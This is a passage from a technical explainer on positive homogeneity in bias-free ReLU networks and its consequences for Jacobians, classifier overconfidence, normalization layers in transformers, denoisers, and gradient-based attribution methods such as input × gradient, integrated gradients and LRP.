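f(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓf(x)⟩ + ⟨b, ∇_b f(x)⟩.

Differentiating f(αx; αb) = αf(x; b) with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives f(x; b) = ∇_x f · x + ∇_b f · b, where ∇_b f contains the derivative of the output with respect to each bias.

At (9, 3) in the running example, the input term is −2·9 + 7·3 = 3. The second ReLU is on and has outgoing weight −3, so the derivative of f with respect to its bias is −3. The bias is −2, so the bias term is (−2)·(−3) = 6. The two terms add up to 3 + 6 = 9, which is f(9, 3).

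Etmann and colleagues obtain the same formula by applying Euler's identity to g. The gradient of g at x is

∇g(x) = ∇ₓf(x) + (x/‖x‖²)·⟨b, ∇_b f(x)⟩,

where the extra part comes from the growth of the biases with ‖y‖. At (9, 3) the squared length is 90, so ∇g = (−2, 7) + (9, 3)·6/90 = (−1.4, 7.2). Its dot product with (9, 3) is −12.6 + 21.6 = 9, as it should be. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a third proof, in which each bias is a weight on an additional input that always equals 1.

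The bias term is the constant term of the affine function on the region that contains x. It stays the same within a region but can jump at a border. Since f is continuous, the input term must then jump by the opposite amount. At (6, 2), where f = 8, the formula for smaller α gives 8 + 0 and the formula for larger α gives 2 + 6.

In trained networks, the bias term can account for much of the score. Etmann and colleagues applied the decomposition to the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. The median size of the input term was about 40% of the median margin in the least robust of their ImageNet models and almost 100% in the most robust.

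### What happens along a ray

With fixed biases, scaling up an input x can change its Jacobian, but only finitely many times. Hein and colleagues prove that for every x there is an α > 0 such that all points βx with β ≥ α lie in one linear region, so the Jacobian is the same at all of these points.

The proof needs only that there are finitely many regions and that each is convex, which holds because linear inequalities define them. If a ray left a region and later returned, the segment between the two visits would lie inside the region by convexity, so the ray would never have left. A ray therefore visits each region at most once and, since there are finitely many, eventually stays in one of them.

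On almost every ray, the final Jacobian is the one the network would have without its biases. This is because the gap between a network and its bias-free copy is bounded, for preactivations as well as outputs. A nonzero preactivation of the copy grows in proportion to α, so it eventually exceeds the gap, and both networks then have the same ReLUs on. A preactivation of exactly zero can change the final Jacobian only on the borders of the copy's regions. In the running example, the final gradient on the ray through (3, 1) is (−2, 7), the same as in the original bias-free network.

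Close to the origin, the biases dominate instead. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that within a small enough ball around the origin, every ReLU network equals some network without hidden biases. In the first layer, a neuron with a negative bias is off throughout such a ball, so we can remove it. A neuron with a positive bias is on and computes w·x + b. Two bias-free ReLUs can reproduce w·x, and we can absorb the constant b into the next layer's biases, where the same argument applies. The biased running example equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) within 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 of the origin.

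If no preactivation is exactly zero at the origin, a small enough ball around the origin lies in a single linear region. Every sufficiently faint image then has the same Jacobian, and so the same gradient saliency map, no matter what it shows.

With biases, the input Jacobian can change many times as an input is scaled. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the linear regions along lines through the origin and a training image. They found roughly one region per neuron, both before and after training. A bias-free network has at most two regions on such a line, one on each side of the origin. The count they found is far below the upper limit of 2 to the power of the number of neurons.

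Hanin and Rolnick's networks started with biases whose standard deviation was only 0.001, and joint scaling explains why even these were enough to produce border crossings. Multiplying every bias by a small positive number c moves a crossing from αx to cαx but doesn't remove it. Small biases therefore give as many crossings as large ones, but closer to the origin. When the biases are exactly zero, all the crossings are at the origin.

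The total number of crossings is therefore also a poor guide to how much a realistic change in brightness affects the Jacobian. Hanin and Rolnick counted crossings along infinite lines, but only those between, say, half and twice the original brightness matter in practice.

### Why confidence tends to 1

A network is affine on the last region of a ray, so its logits eventually change at constant rates along the ray. Hein and colleagues use this to prove that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from the origin, provided that no two logits have the same gradient on any linear region. Under this condition, for almost every x, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

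To see why, write the logits on the last region as f(αx) = αVx + a, where row k of V is the gradient v_k of logit k. The difference between logits k and j is

α⟨v_k − v_j, x⟩ + a_k − a_j.

If class k has the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so the constants a become negligible and its softmax probability approaches 1. Because the gradients differ, ties between the ⟨v_k, x⟩ occur only on a set of measure zero. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to make classifiers less confident, slows the approach to 1 but doesn't change the limit.

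In a bias-free network, scaling the input x by α > 0 multiplies every logit by α, so the predicted class stays the same. If the network has biases, the predicted class can change as α grows, and the class predicted for large α may differ from the one predicted at x.

A small network can easily violate the condition on gradients, though Hein and colleagues call it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would. If we turn the running example into a two-class network with logits f and 0, both logits have gradient (0, 0) wherever both ReLUs are off. That region extends to infinity, and the confidence is 0.5 throughout it. The theorem fails only for rays that end up in this region.

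The more serious limitation for images is that pixel values are bounded. If they must lie between 0 and 1, α can grow only until the brightest pixel reaches 1, which may happen long before the ray enters its last region. Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest α ≥ 1 at which a classifier became 99.9% confident. The medians were:

| Training | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
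|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| For low confidence on noise | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |

Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When Hein and colleagues moved them back into the allowed range, the ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. This procedure is useful for finding inputs that fool a classifier, but the theorem doesn't predict the result, because setting every pixel above 1 back to 1 changes the input's direction and moves it off the original ray.

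The theorem applies however the network was trained, so avoiding the limit of 1 requires a different kind of classifier. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights, which is only needed in the last layer. With two classes, this approximately divides the logit by a measure of its uncertainty. Far from the origin, the logit and this measure both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 1.

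In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) add a second network that estimates the probability p that an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. They multiply the classifier's probabilities by p and add (1 − p)/K to each of the K classes. The second network's output weights are all negative. As the input moves outward along a ray and the activations in that network's last hidden layer grow, its score falls without limit, p goes to 0, and the probability of every class approaches 1/K. The proof requires this growth, which occurred in every case Meinke et al. checked.

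### Subtracting a mean moves the origin

Image classifiers often subtract a mean m from the pixels before the first layer. If g is a bias-free network, the complete classifier is f(x) = g(x − m), and it is homogeneous around m instead of around the origin:

f(m + α(x − m)) = αf(x).

If a bias-free ReLU network first subtracts a fixed mean m from its input, its Jacobian is the same at m + α(x − m) as at x for any α > 0. Scaling the contrast around the mean, meaning each pixel's difference from m, therefore leaves the Jacobian unchanged. Scaling raw brightness, which replaces x with αx, can change it because αx − m usually points in a different direction from x − m.

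For example, let g be the original bias-free running example, with m = (1, 2) and x = (4, 3). Then x − m = (3, 1), and the gradient is (−2, 7). Tripling the contrast around m gives the raw input (10, 5), which becomes (9, 3) after subtraction, so the gradient is unchanged. Tripling the brightness gives (12, 9), which becomes (11, 7). The second preactivation is now 11 − 14 = −3, so the gradient changes to (1, 1).

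If m is a single value per color channel, shrinking α fades the image to a uniform color instead of black. Dividing by a standard deviation after the subtraction is also common and does no harm, because it only multiplies each pixel by a fixed positive number.

Whether an experiment finds scale invariance can thus depend on whether the inputs are scaled before or after the mean is subtracted. The bias-free networks of Geng and colleagues kept their accuracy even when their inputs were scaled by 0.0001. That would have been impossible if a nonzero mean m had been subtracted after the scaling, because every input would then have been almost exactly −m.

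Subtracting a constant vector m from the input has the same effect as giving the first layer the biases −W₁m. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses this equivalence to build two networks whose inputs differ by a constant shift. Adjusting the first layer's biases in one network cancels the shift, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients.

We can also use the equivalence in reverse to look for a point around which a network with biases is homogeneous. If only the first layer has biases, the network is homogeneous around any point c with W₁c = −b₁. For the biased running example, this means c₁ + c₂ = 0 and c₁ − 2c₂ = 2, so c = (2/3, −2/3). The bias of −2 shifts the whole bias-free network so that its four regions meet at c. Larger networks usually have no such point. A first layer with more neurons than inputs gives more equations than unknowns, and even if those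 equations have a solution c, biases in deeper layers generally destroy the homogeneity around it.

### Biases inside batch normalization

In batch normalization, the stored mean m and the learned shift β together act as a bias of β − sm on each channel, where s = γ/√(v + ε).

For example, batch normalization with a stored mean of 2, s = 1 and β = 0 changes the second neuron of the bias-free running example from x₁ − 2x₂ to x₁ − 2x₂ − 2. This gives the biased network from the start of this section.

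Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters. Joint scaling and the decomposition of the output both remain valid as long as b includes the hidden biases. Joint scaling multiplies β and the stored mean by α and leaves γ, v and ε unchanged, so the layer's output is also multiplied by α.

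## Which layers and architectures have the property, and can it be imposed on the rest?

Removing every bias from a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would not make it homogeneous. Several of its layers respond to scaling in other ways, as do some older activation functions:

| Layer | What happens when its input grows by a factor α | Limit for large α |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | the output levels off | a step function, degree 0 |
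| GELU, SiLU | a smooth gate opens or closes further | ReLU, degree 1 |
| Softmax attention | the scores grow by α² | the top-scoring position wins, degree 1 |
| SwiGLU | two factors both grow | degree 2 |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | nothing | degree 0 at every α |

### Smooth activation functions

Among functions that act on each entry separately, only ReLU and its leaky variants are homogeneous. Homogeneity requires φ(t) = tφ(1) for positive t and φ(t) = |t|φ(−1) for negative t, so φ must consist of two linear pieces that meet at zero.

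Tanh is close to the identity near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so its derivative approaches zero as the input grows in magnitude. GELU and SiLU are closer to positively homogeneous. Each multiplies its input t by a gate between 0 and 1, which for SiLU is the sigmoid σ(t). Thus SiLU(αt)/α = t·σ(αt), which approaches ReLU(t) as α grows and t/2 as α shrinks to zero. GELU has the same two limits.

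If we replace the ReLUs in the bias-free running example with SiLUs, the gradient changes along the ray through (3, 1):

| Input | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0003, 0.0001) | (−2, 7) | (−1.00, 3.50) |
| (3, 1) | (−2, 7) | (−1.73, 6.62) |
| (30, 10) | (−2, 7) | (−2.00, 7.00) |

Near the origin every gate is close to 1/2, so the gradient is about (−1, 3.5) whatever the input's direction. Very faint inputs therefore all get nearly the same saliency map, as they usually do in a network with hidden biases.

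The curvature near zero can also be useful. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) use the quadratic term of GELU to build a layer that approximately multiplies two numbers, an operation of degree 2.

### Attention and gates

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the token's vector by fixed matrices. A token's attention scores are the dot products of its query with all the keys. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

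Scaling all the token vectors by α scales the values by α but the scores by α². If a token's scores are 1 and 0, its weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the vectors changes the scores to 4 and 0 and the weights to 0.98 and 0.02. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the top-scoring value, and as α approaches zero, the weights become equal. "Hard" attention, a variant common in theoretical work, gives weight only to the top-scoring positions. It is homogeneous at every scale because multiplying the scores by α² doesn't change their order.

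SwiGLU, a gated layer in many language models, multiplies two branches entry by entry. If both branches have degree 1, their product has degree 2. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the corresponding form of Euler's identity: without biases, the Jacobian times the input equals 2f(x). SwiGLU only approaches degree 2 for large inputs because one of its branches contains a SiLU.

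Multiplying homogeneous functions adds their degrees, and composing them multiplies their degrees. A sum is homogeneous only if its terms have the same degree, so a skip connection preserves homogeneity only if the branches it adds match in degree.

### Normalization and the degree-0 rule

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both compute the divisor from the current input, so doubling the input doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged. Batch normalization at test time divides by a stored constant instead.

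Such functions have degree 0. With k = 0, the earlier rule for derivatives and Euler's identity give

J(αx) = J(x)/α and J(x)x = 0.

The second equation holds because moving x along its ray doesn't change the output. A learned shift after the normalization doesn't affect either equation, since a constant also has degree 0.

The function g(x) = x/‖x‖ maps (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). Its Jacobian at (3, 4) has rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). At (6, 8), every entry of the Jacobian is half as large. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the Jacobian of RMSNorm in the same form, as a projection that removes the component along x, divided by the root mean square of x.

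The factor 1/α affects training too. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that the very large activations that appear at some tokens in transformers reduce the gradient that reaches earlier layers. The reduction applies only to the part of the gradient that passes through the normalization. In the common pre-norm design, a block computes h + F(Norm(h)), and the skip connection passes the gradient back at full size.

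A residual block that computes h + F(Norm(h)) is not homogeneous of any degree, because h has degree 1 and F(Norm(h)) has degree 0. Scaling up the token vectors h therefore makes the block's contribution F(Norm(h)) small relative to h.

Most pre-norm transformers also normalize the final hidden vector h before computing the logits, so the gradient of the loss with respect to h is perpendicular to h, and making h longer doesn't reduce the loss. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that without this normalization, once the correct class has the largest logit, training can always reduce the loss a little by making h longer. In their experiments, the logits then grew rapidly.

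They also replaced the normalization layers inside small language models with fixed scalings, phasing them in during training. Validation loss rose by only about 0.7–1.5%. The replacements are linear, but the networks are still not homogeneous because they contain softmax attention and SwiGLU.

### Input × gradient in transformers

In a bias-free ReLU network, the input × gradient attributions x_i ∂f/∂x_i add up to f(x). Researchers call this property conservation or completeness. For a degree-0 function, the attributions add up to zero. If a transformer normalized each token's vector first, each token's attributions would add up to exactly zero, whatever the token contributed to the output.

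In practice the cancellation isn't quite exact, because normalization layers add a small constant ε to the variance. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that LayerNorm multiplies the sum of the attributions by ε/(ε + v), where v is the variance of the layer's input. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the sum remains.

Attention breaks conservation as well. Let y be the output at one position when the token vectors are x_i, the scores q_i and the weights p_i. Scaling every token vector by α gives

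y(α) = α Σ_i x_i p_i(α²q).

At α = 1, the derivative with respect to α is y + 2 Cov(q, x), where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities and the factor of 2 comes from the α² in the scores. For a degree-1 layer, the derivative would be y alone. The same covariance term appears in the conservation equation of Ali and colleagues.

They compared the sum of the attributions with the output score in two trained transformers. On a version of MNIST that divides each digit into patches, the sum and the score were almost anticorrelated.

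Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when computing the gradient. Each layer then acts as a fixed matrix, and conservation returns except for the effect of biases. They tested the attributions by adding tokens or patches to an empty input, from most to least relevant, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Higher scores are better:

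| Gradient | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | MNIST patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm divisor constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from LayerNorm. In the MNIST column, the ordinary gradient scored 0.942, so attributions can rank features well even if their sum is badly wrong.

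Mehri and colleagues also found mixed results for image transformers. They applied comparable corrections and tested the attributions by hiding the highest-ranked parts of an image first. Averaged over four datasets, the score of input × gradient rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, compared with 26.9 for a random ranking, and on medical X-rays it fell. The score of a method that sums these attributions over all layers, including the biases, rose from 48.1 to 62.8.

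*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the same idea to entire language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Golden freezes the normalization divisors, gates and attention weights at their values for one input. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, the resulting "detached Jacobian" reproduces the model's output vector when multiplied by the token vectors, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

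The detached Jacobian is not the model's derivative. For x/‖x‖ at (3, 4), freezing the divisor gives the matrix I/5, which reproduces the output (0.6, 0.8) but wrongly predicts that doubling the input would double the output. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian reconstructs the output only at the input where he computed it. In a bias-free ReLU network, the ordinary Jacobian both reproduces the output and predicts the effect of small input changes. In a transformer, the detached Jacobian does the first and the ordinary Jacobian does the second, so a gradient-based attack needs the ordinary one.

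There is also more than one way to freeze a network. For SwiGLU, Golden freezes the SiLU branch and assigns all the credit to the other, while Mehri and colleagues halve the gradient of both. Mehri and colleagues prove that if both branches satisfy conservation, any two weights that add to 1 preserve the correct total. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine how much credit each feature should get.

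### Removing every additive constant

The most direct way to impose homogeneity is to build a network from homogeneous layers and leave out the additive constants. Mohan and colleagues did this for denoisers after measuring the constants' effect. A ReLU denoiser with biases acts as an affine function at a given image, and they call the constant term of that function the net bias.

They trained such networks on different ranges of the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise when pixel values run from 0 to 255. With training levels from 0 to 100, the net bias stayed small. With levels up to 55 or 30, the net bias was small within the training range but grew "explosively" beyond it, and denoising deteriorated at the same point.

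They then trained networks with and without additive constants (biases) on noise levels from 0 to 10 and tested them at noise level 90. The ordinary network did poorly, while the bias-free version matched the best denoisers of the time. The same happened with four architectures. Because the networks in each pair differed only in these constants, this is good evidence that the constants caused the failure.

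Homogeneity explains part of the result. If x is the clean image and n is noise with standard deviation 1, a homogeneous denoiser satisfies

f(x + 90n) = 9·f(x/9 + 10n).

Because a bias-free network is positively homogeneous, removing noise of level 90 is the same task for it as removing noise of level 10 from an image one ninth as bright. The network still has to do well on such dim images, which homogeneity doesn't guarantee. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their observations show only that bias prevents generalization, not how the bias-free networks achieve it. Removing the bias terms didn't help networks generalize to new levels of blur.

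Since f(y) = J(y)y, each output pixel is the dot product of the noisy image with one row of the Jacobian. Mohan and colleagues interpret these rows as filters that adapt to the image. In their examples, the weights in each row add up to about one, and the filters average over larger areas as the noise increases but avoid blurring across edges. Because the Jacobian is scale-invariant, the filters can depend on the strength of the noise relative to the image, but not on the overall brightness of the noisy image.

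The Jacobian's singular values s_i, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, also indicate how much noise gets through. Noise with standard deviation σ contributes an expected squared error of about σ² Σ s_i². In the networks tested, Σ s_i² fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so the squared error grew roughly in proportion to σ rather than σ².

A network described as "bias-free" isn't always homogeneous. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, build a combined classifier and denoiser from bias-free convolutions. The network isn't homogeneous because its blocks contain GELUs and a group normalization layer, which divides by statistics of the current input.

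### Designing scale-equivariant modules

Another approach is to redesign the layers that break the property. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, do this for image denoising, where "scale-equivariant" means homogeneous. They replace LayerNorm with two modules:

- Constant scaling divides by the square root of the number of channels and multiplies by learned weights, so it is a fixed linear map.
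- The self-modulator normalizes the features F, multiplies them by γ(F) and adds β(F). Both γ and β are linear in F, so the product has degree 0 + 1 = 1, as does the added term.

Their gating module multiplies two signals, which would give degree 2, and includes a scaling term that brings the degree back to 1.

Before adding these modules, they compared a plain network of convolutions and ReLUs with eight more elaborate denoisers that aren't homogeneous, all trained on ordinary Gaussian noise. On that type of noise, the plain network had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher is better) of 32.85 dB, and the best competitor had 32.99 dB. On a mixture of noise types not used in training, the plain network scored 21.67 dB and the others between 16.57 and 21.19 dB. This comparison is less controlled than that of Mohan and colleagues, since the networks differ in much more than homogeneity.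 On a second set of images, the full design scored 24.23 dB on the mixture, and its best competitor 23.66 dB.

Zhang and Guo also argue that homogeneity lets a network handle noise whose strength varies from pixel to pixel. That doesn't follow, because homogeneity concerns a single factor for the whole image. For example, the filter (1, −1) turns the pixels (1, 1) into 0. Doubling only the second pixel gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is not a multiple of 0. Their good results on uneven noise are therefore empirical and don't follow from the definition.

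### Wrapping an arbitrary network

We can also make any network g homogeneous without changing its layers, by normalizing its input and rescaling its output:

F(x) = ‖x‖·g(x/‖x‖), with F(0) = 0.

The wrapper F(x) = ‖x‖·g(x/‖x‖) makes any network g positively homogeneous. Replacing x with αx, for α > 0, leaves x/‖x‖ unchanged and multiplies ‖x‖ by α, so F(αx) = αF(x). The wrapper can represent every positively homogeneous function f, since f(x) = ‖x‖·f(x/‖x‖).

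With u = x/‖x‖, the product rule gives the Jacobian

J_F(x) = g(u)uᵀ + J_g(u)(I − uuᵀ).

The Jacobian of F(x) = ‖x‖g(u), where u = x/‖x‖, depends only on the direction u, so it is scale-invariant. Multiplying it by x removes the term containing the derivative of g and leaves F(x), which is Euler's identity. If g is smooth, F is continuously differentiable everywhere except possibly at the origin, so it meets the textbook condition for Euler's theorem, unlike nearly all bias-free ReLU networks.

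Wrapping an already trained network changes its function, because the wrapper evaluates g only at inputs of length 1. In the running example with a bias of −2 in the second ReLU, that ReLU is off at length 1 in the direction of (3, 1). The wrapped network therefore gives 4 at (3, 1) and 12 at (9, 3), whereas the original gives 4 and 9. It is better to train the network inside the wrapper.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, do so for a stronger property. A denoiser is normalization-equivariant if

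f(ay + b𝟏) = af(y) + b𝟏 for every a > 0 and every b,

where 𝟏 is the image whose pixels all equal 1. Changing the contrast or adding a uniform brightness to the input then changes the output in the same way. With b = 0 this is homogeneity. Their wrapper is

f(y) = s·g((y − m𝟏)/s) + m𝟏,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all pixel values in y.

They prove that a function is normalization-equivariant if and only if it has this form on non-uniform images and returns uniform images unchanged. A function of this form is equivariant because replacing y with ay + b𝟏 turns m into am + b and s into as, and leaves the input to g unchanged. For the converse, let z = (y − m𝟏)/s, so that y = sz + m𝟏. Equivariance gives f(y) = s·f(z) + m𝟏, so we can take g to be f restricted to images with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For uniform images, homogeneity gives f(0) = 0, and adding b𝟏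 then gives f(b𝟏) = b𝟏.

The wrapper costs little accuracy when the test noise matches the training noise. For DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, Saied and Fleuret report these PSNRs on the Set12 test images:

| Version of DnCNN | Noise 10 | Noise 25 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 34.92 | 30.50 | 27.17 |
| Bias-free | 34.41 | 30.42 | 27.19 |
| Normalization-equivariant in every layer | 34.65 | 30.37 | 27.20 |
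| Wrapped | 34.77 | 30.43 | 27.22 |

The two middle versions also lack batch normalization, so their lower scores at noise 10 may not come from equivariance. Wrapping SwinIR, a transformer denoiser, reduced its PSNR from 29.38 to 29.30 at noise 25 on another test set.

The benefit appears when the training and test noise levels differ. After training at noise 10, the unmodified SwinIR failed badly at noise 90, while the wrapped one remained stable. Another test filled in missing pixels by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from noise about 25 times the training level. The wrapped denoiser reached 23.87 decibels, compared with 6.08 for the unwrapped one.

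The wrapper added no measurable time on a GPU but slowed SwinIR's training steps by 12% on a CPU. Building equivariance into every layer of a DnCNN variant made its training steps take 1.6 times as long.

Saied and Fleuret also help explain why equivariant denoisers generalize. They measured the difficulty of each training patch by the distance between its noisy and clean versions after normalization. Difficulties vary widely even at one noise level because natural images contain both flat and detailed patches. The central 95% of difficulties at noise 10 covered 88% of patches at noise 50, but the central 95% at noise 50 covered only 19% of patches at noise 10. This fits their finding that denoisers generalize better to higher noise than to lower noise.

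Since the wrapped SwinIR is homogeneous, f(y) = J(y)y wherever it is differentiable, despite its attention and LayerNorm layers. No freezing is necessary because J is the true derivative. Differentiating the definition with respect to b gives J(y)𝟏 = 𝟏, which means every row of J(y) sums to one. Differentiating it with respect to y gives J(ay + b𝟏) = J(y), so the Jacobian stays the same when the contrast changes around any uniform gray level.

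### What a wrapped classifier gives up

In a homogeneous classifier, the input's magnitude can't influence the predicted class. If a night photograph were an exact darkened copy of a daytime one, the classifier would assign both to the same class. This limitation applies to bias-free networks as much as to those made homogeneous by a wrapper. In a normalization-equivariant design, uniform shifts in brightness wouldn't change the predicted class either.

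For a classifier, the final multiplication by ‖x‖ changes the gradient but not the predicted class. Suppose g(x) = x₁ + x₂, with the sign giving the class. With the multiplication, the wrapped score is x₁ + x₂, and its gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 1). Without it, the score is (x₁ + x₂)/‖x‖, and the gradient there is about (−0.06, 0.19). The input × gradient attributions are 3 and 1 in the first case and about −0.19 and 0.19 in the second, so x₁ counts against the class only when the multiplication is left out, even though the prediction is the same.

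## What do gradient saliency maps show in a bias-free network?

In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian is scale-invariant, so dimming or brightening an image by a constant factor does not change the gradient saliency map of a logit. If a photograph is dimmed until it is nearly black, its logits are close to zero, but its gradient map is as strong as the original's.

Input × gradient does scale with the input. The attributions are (−6, 7) at (3, 1) and (−12, 14) at (6, 2). At each point they add up to the logit, by Euler's identity. Their ratio is the same at both points, so the two heat maps look identical if software normalizes them for display.

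The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while input × gradient measures how much each input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts someone's future capital from two investments, x₁ and x₂, as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, input × gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

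Maps of probabilities or losses are not scale-invariant, even in a bias-free network. If the running example has two classes with logits f and 0, the gradient of the positive class's probability p is p(1 − p) times ∇f. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.197 at (3, 1) and 0.00005 at (30, 10). With three or more classes, scaling the input can change the map's pattern as well as its magnitude, because it changes how much each of the other classes contributes.

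Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, give another reason to use logits. A probability can't exceed 1, so when several features are each enough for a confident prediction, a small total is divided among them. In their example, the probability is σ(x₁ + x₂). With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, their attribution method gives x₁ a contribution of 0.5. Raising x₂ to 100 cuts that contribution to 0.25, although x₁ still contributes 100 to the logit.

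### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

A feature can affect a network's output even where its gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input × gradient attribution for x is also zero, even though x is the only feature.

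Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline.

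This example has a hidden bias of 1. In a bias-free network, the line from zero to x lies on a single ray, and the gradient is constant along it. Averaging a constant changes nothing, so

IG_i(x) = x_i ∂f/∂x_i.

For a bias-free ReLU network, integrated gradients from a zero baseline are therefore exactly input × gradient. In the running example, the gradient is (−2, 7) all along the line from the baseline to (3, 1), so both methods give (−6, 7). Computing this takes one gradient evaluation, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 to approximate the integral for ordinary networks.

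Hesse and colleagues prove that for a positively homogeneous function of degree k ≥ 1, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal input × gradient divided by k. This follows because the gradient at tx is t^{k−1} times the gradient at x, and the integral of t^{k−1} from 0 to 1 is 1/k. For the squared length of x, which has degree 2, input × gradient gives 2x_i² for each feature, while integrated gradients give x_i², which correctly sum to the squared length. With degree 0, the integral of 1/t diverges, so integrated gradients from zero generally have no finite value.

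In the running example, the input × gradient attributions add up to f wherever the gradient exists, even though f isn't linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, is therefore too strict in listing input × gradient as complete only when f is linear.

The path from the baseline can also run along a kink. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that max(x, y) is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane but has no partial derivatives on the line x = y. They prove that integrated gradients sum to the difference in f between the input and the baseline if f is Lipschitz (it changes at a bounded rate) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. A bias-free network meets the differentiability condition exactly when it is differentiable at the input x, since the derivative exists on all of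 a ray or on none of it.

In the running example, the condition fails at (2, 1). The attributions there are (2, 1) if the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, and (−4, 7) if it sets the slope to 1. Both pairs add up to f(2, 1) = 3, but x₁ counts for the class in the first and against it in the second.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a logit and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. LRP divides this among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed to the preactivation. If a_i are the inputs to a layer, w_ij the weights and z_j the preactivations, the simplest rule is

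R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j.

At (3, 1) in the running example, it works as follows:

- The logit is 1 = 4 − 3, so the two hidden neurons receive relevances of 4 and −3.
- The first neuron's preactivation is 4 = 3 + 1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.
- The second neuron's preactivation is 1 = 3 − 2, so its relevance of −3 splits into −9 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

The totals are −6 and 7, the same as for input × gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues show why the two match in general. The output of an active ReLU equals its preactivation, so the z_j in the denominator cancels the activation in the numerator of the next layer up. Only the input and the products of weights along active paths remain, and those products sum to the gradient.

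Ancona and colleagues extend the argument to other activation functions. They prove that LRP is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a sigmoid, the ratio can become huge when the input is near zero, and the resulting maps concentrate on a few features.

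The match with input × gradient also holds in networks with biases if z_j includes the bias, but then the biases absorb some of the relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that without biases, each layer passes on exactly the total relevance it received, so the relevance at the input sums to the logit.

Implementations of LRP usually add a small ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that input × gradient has the advantage of needing no ε, because it involves no division.

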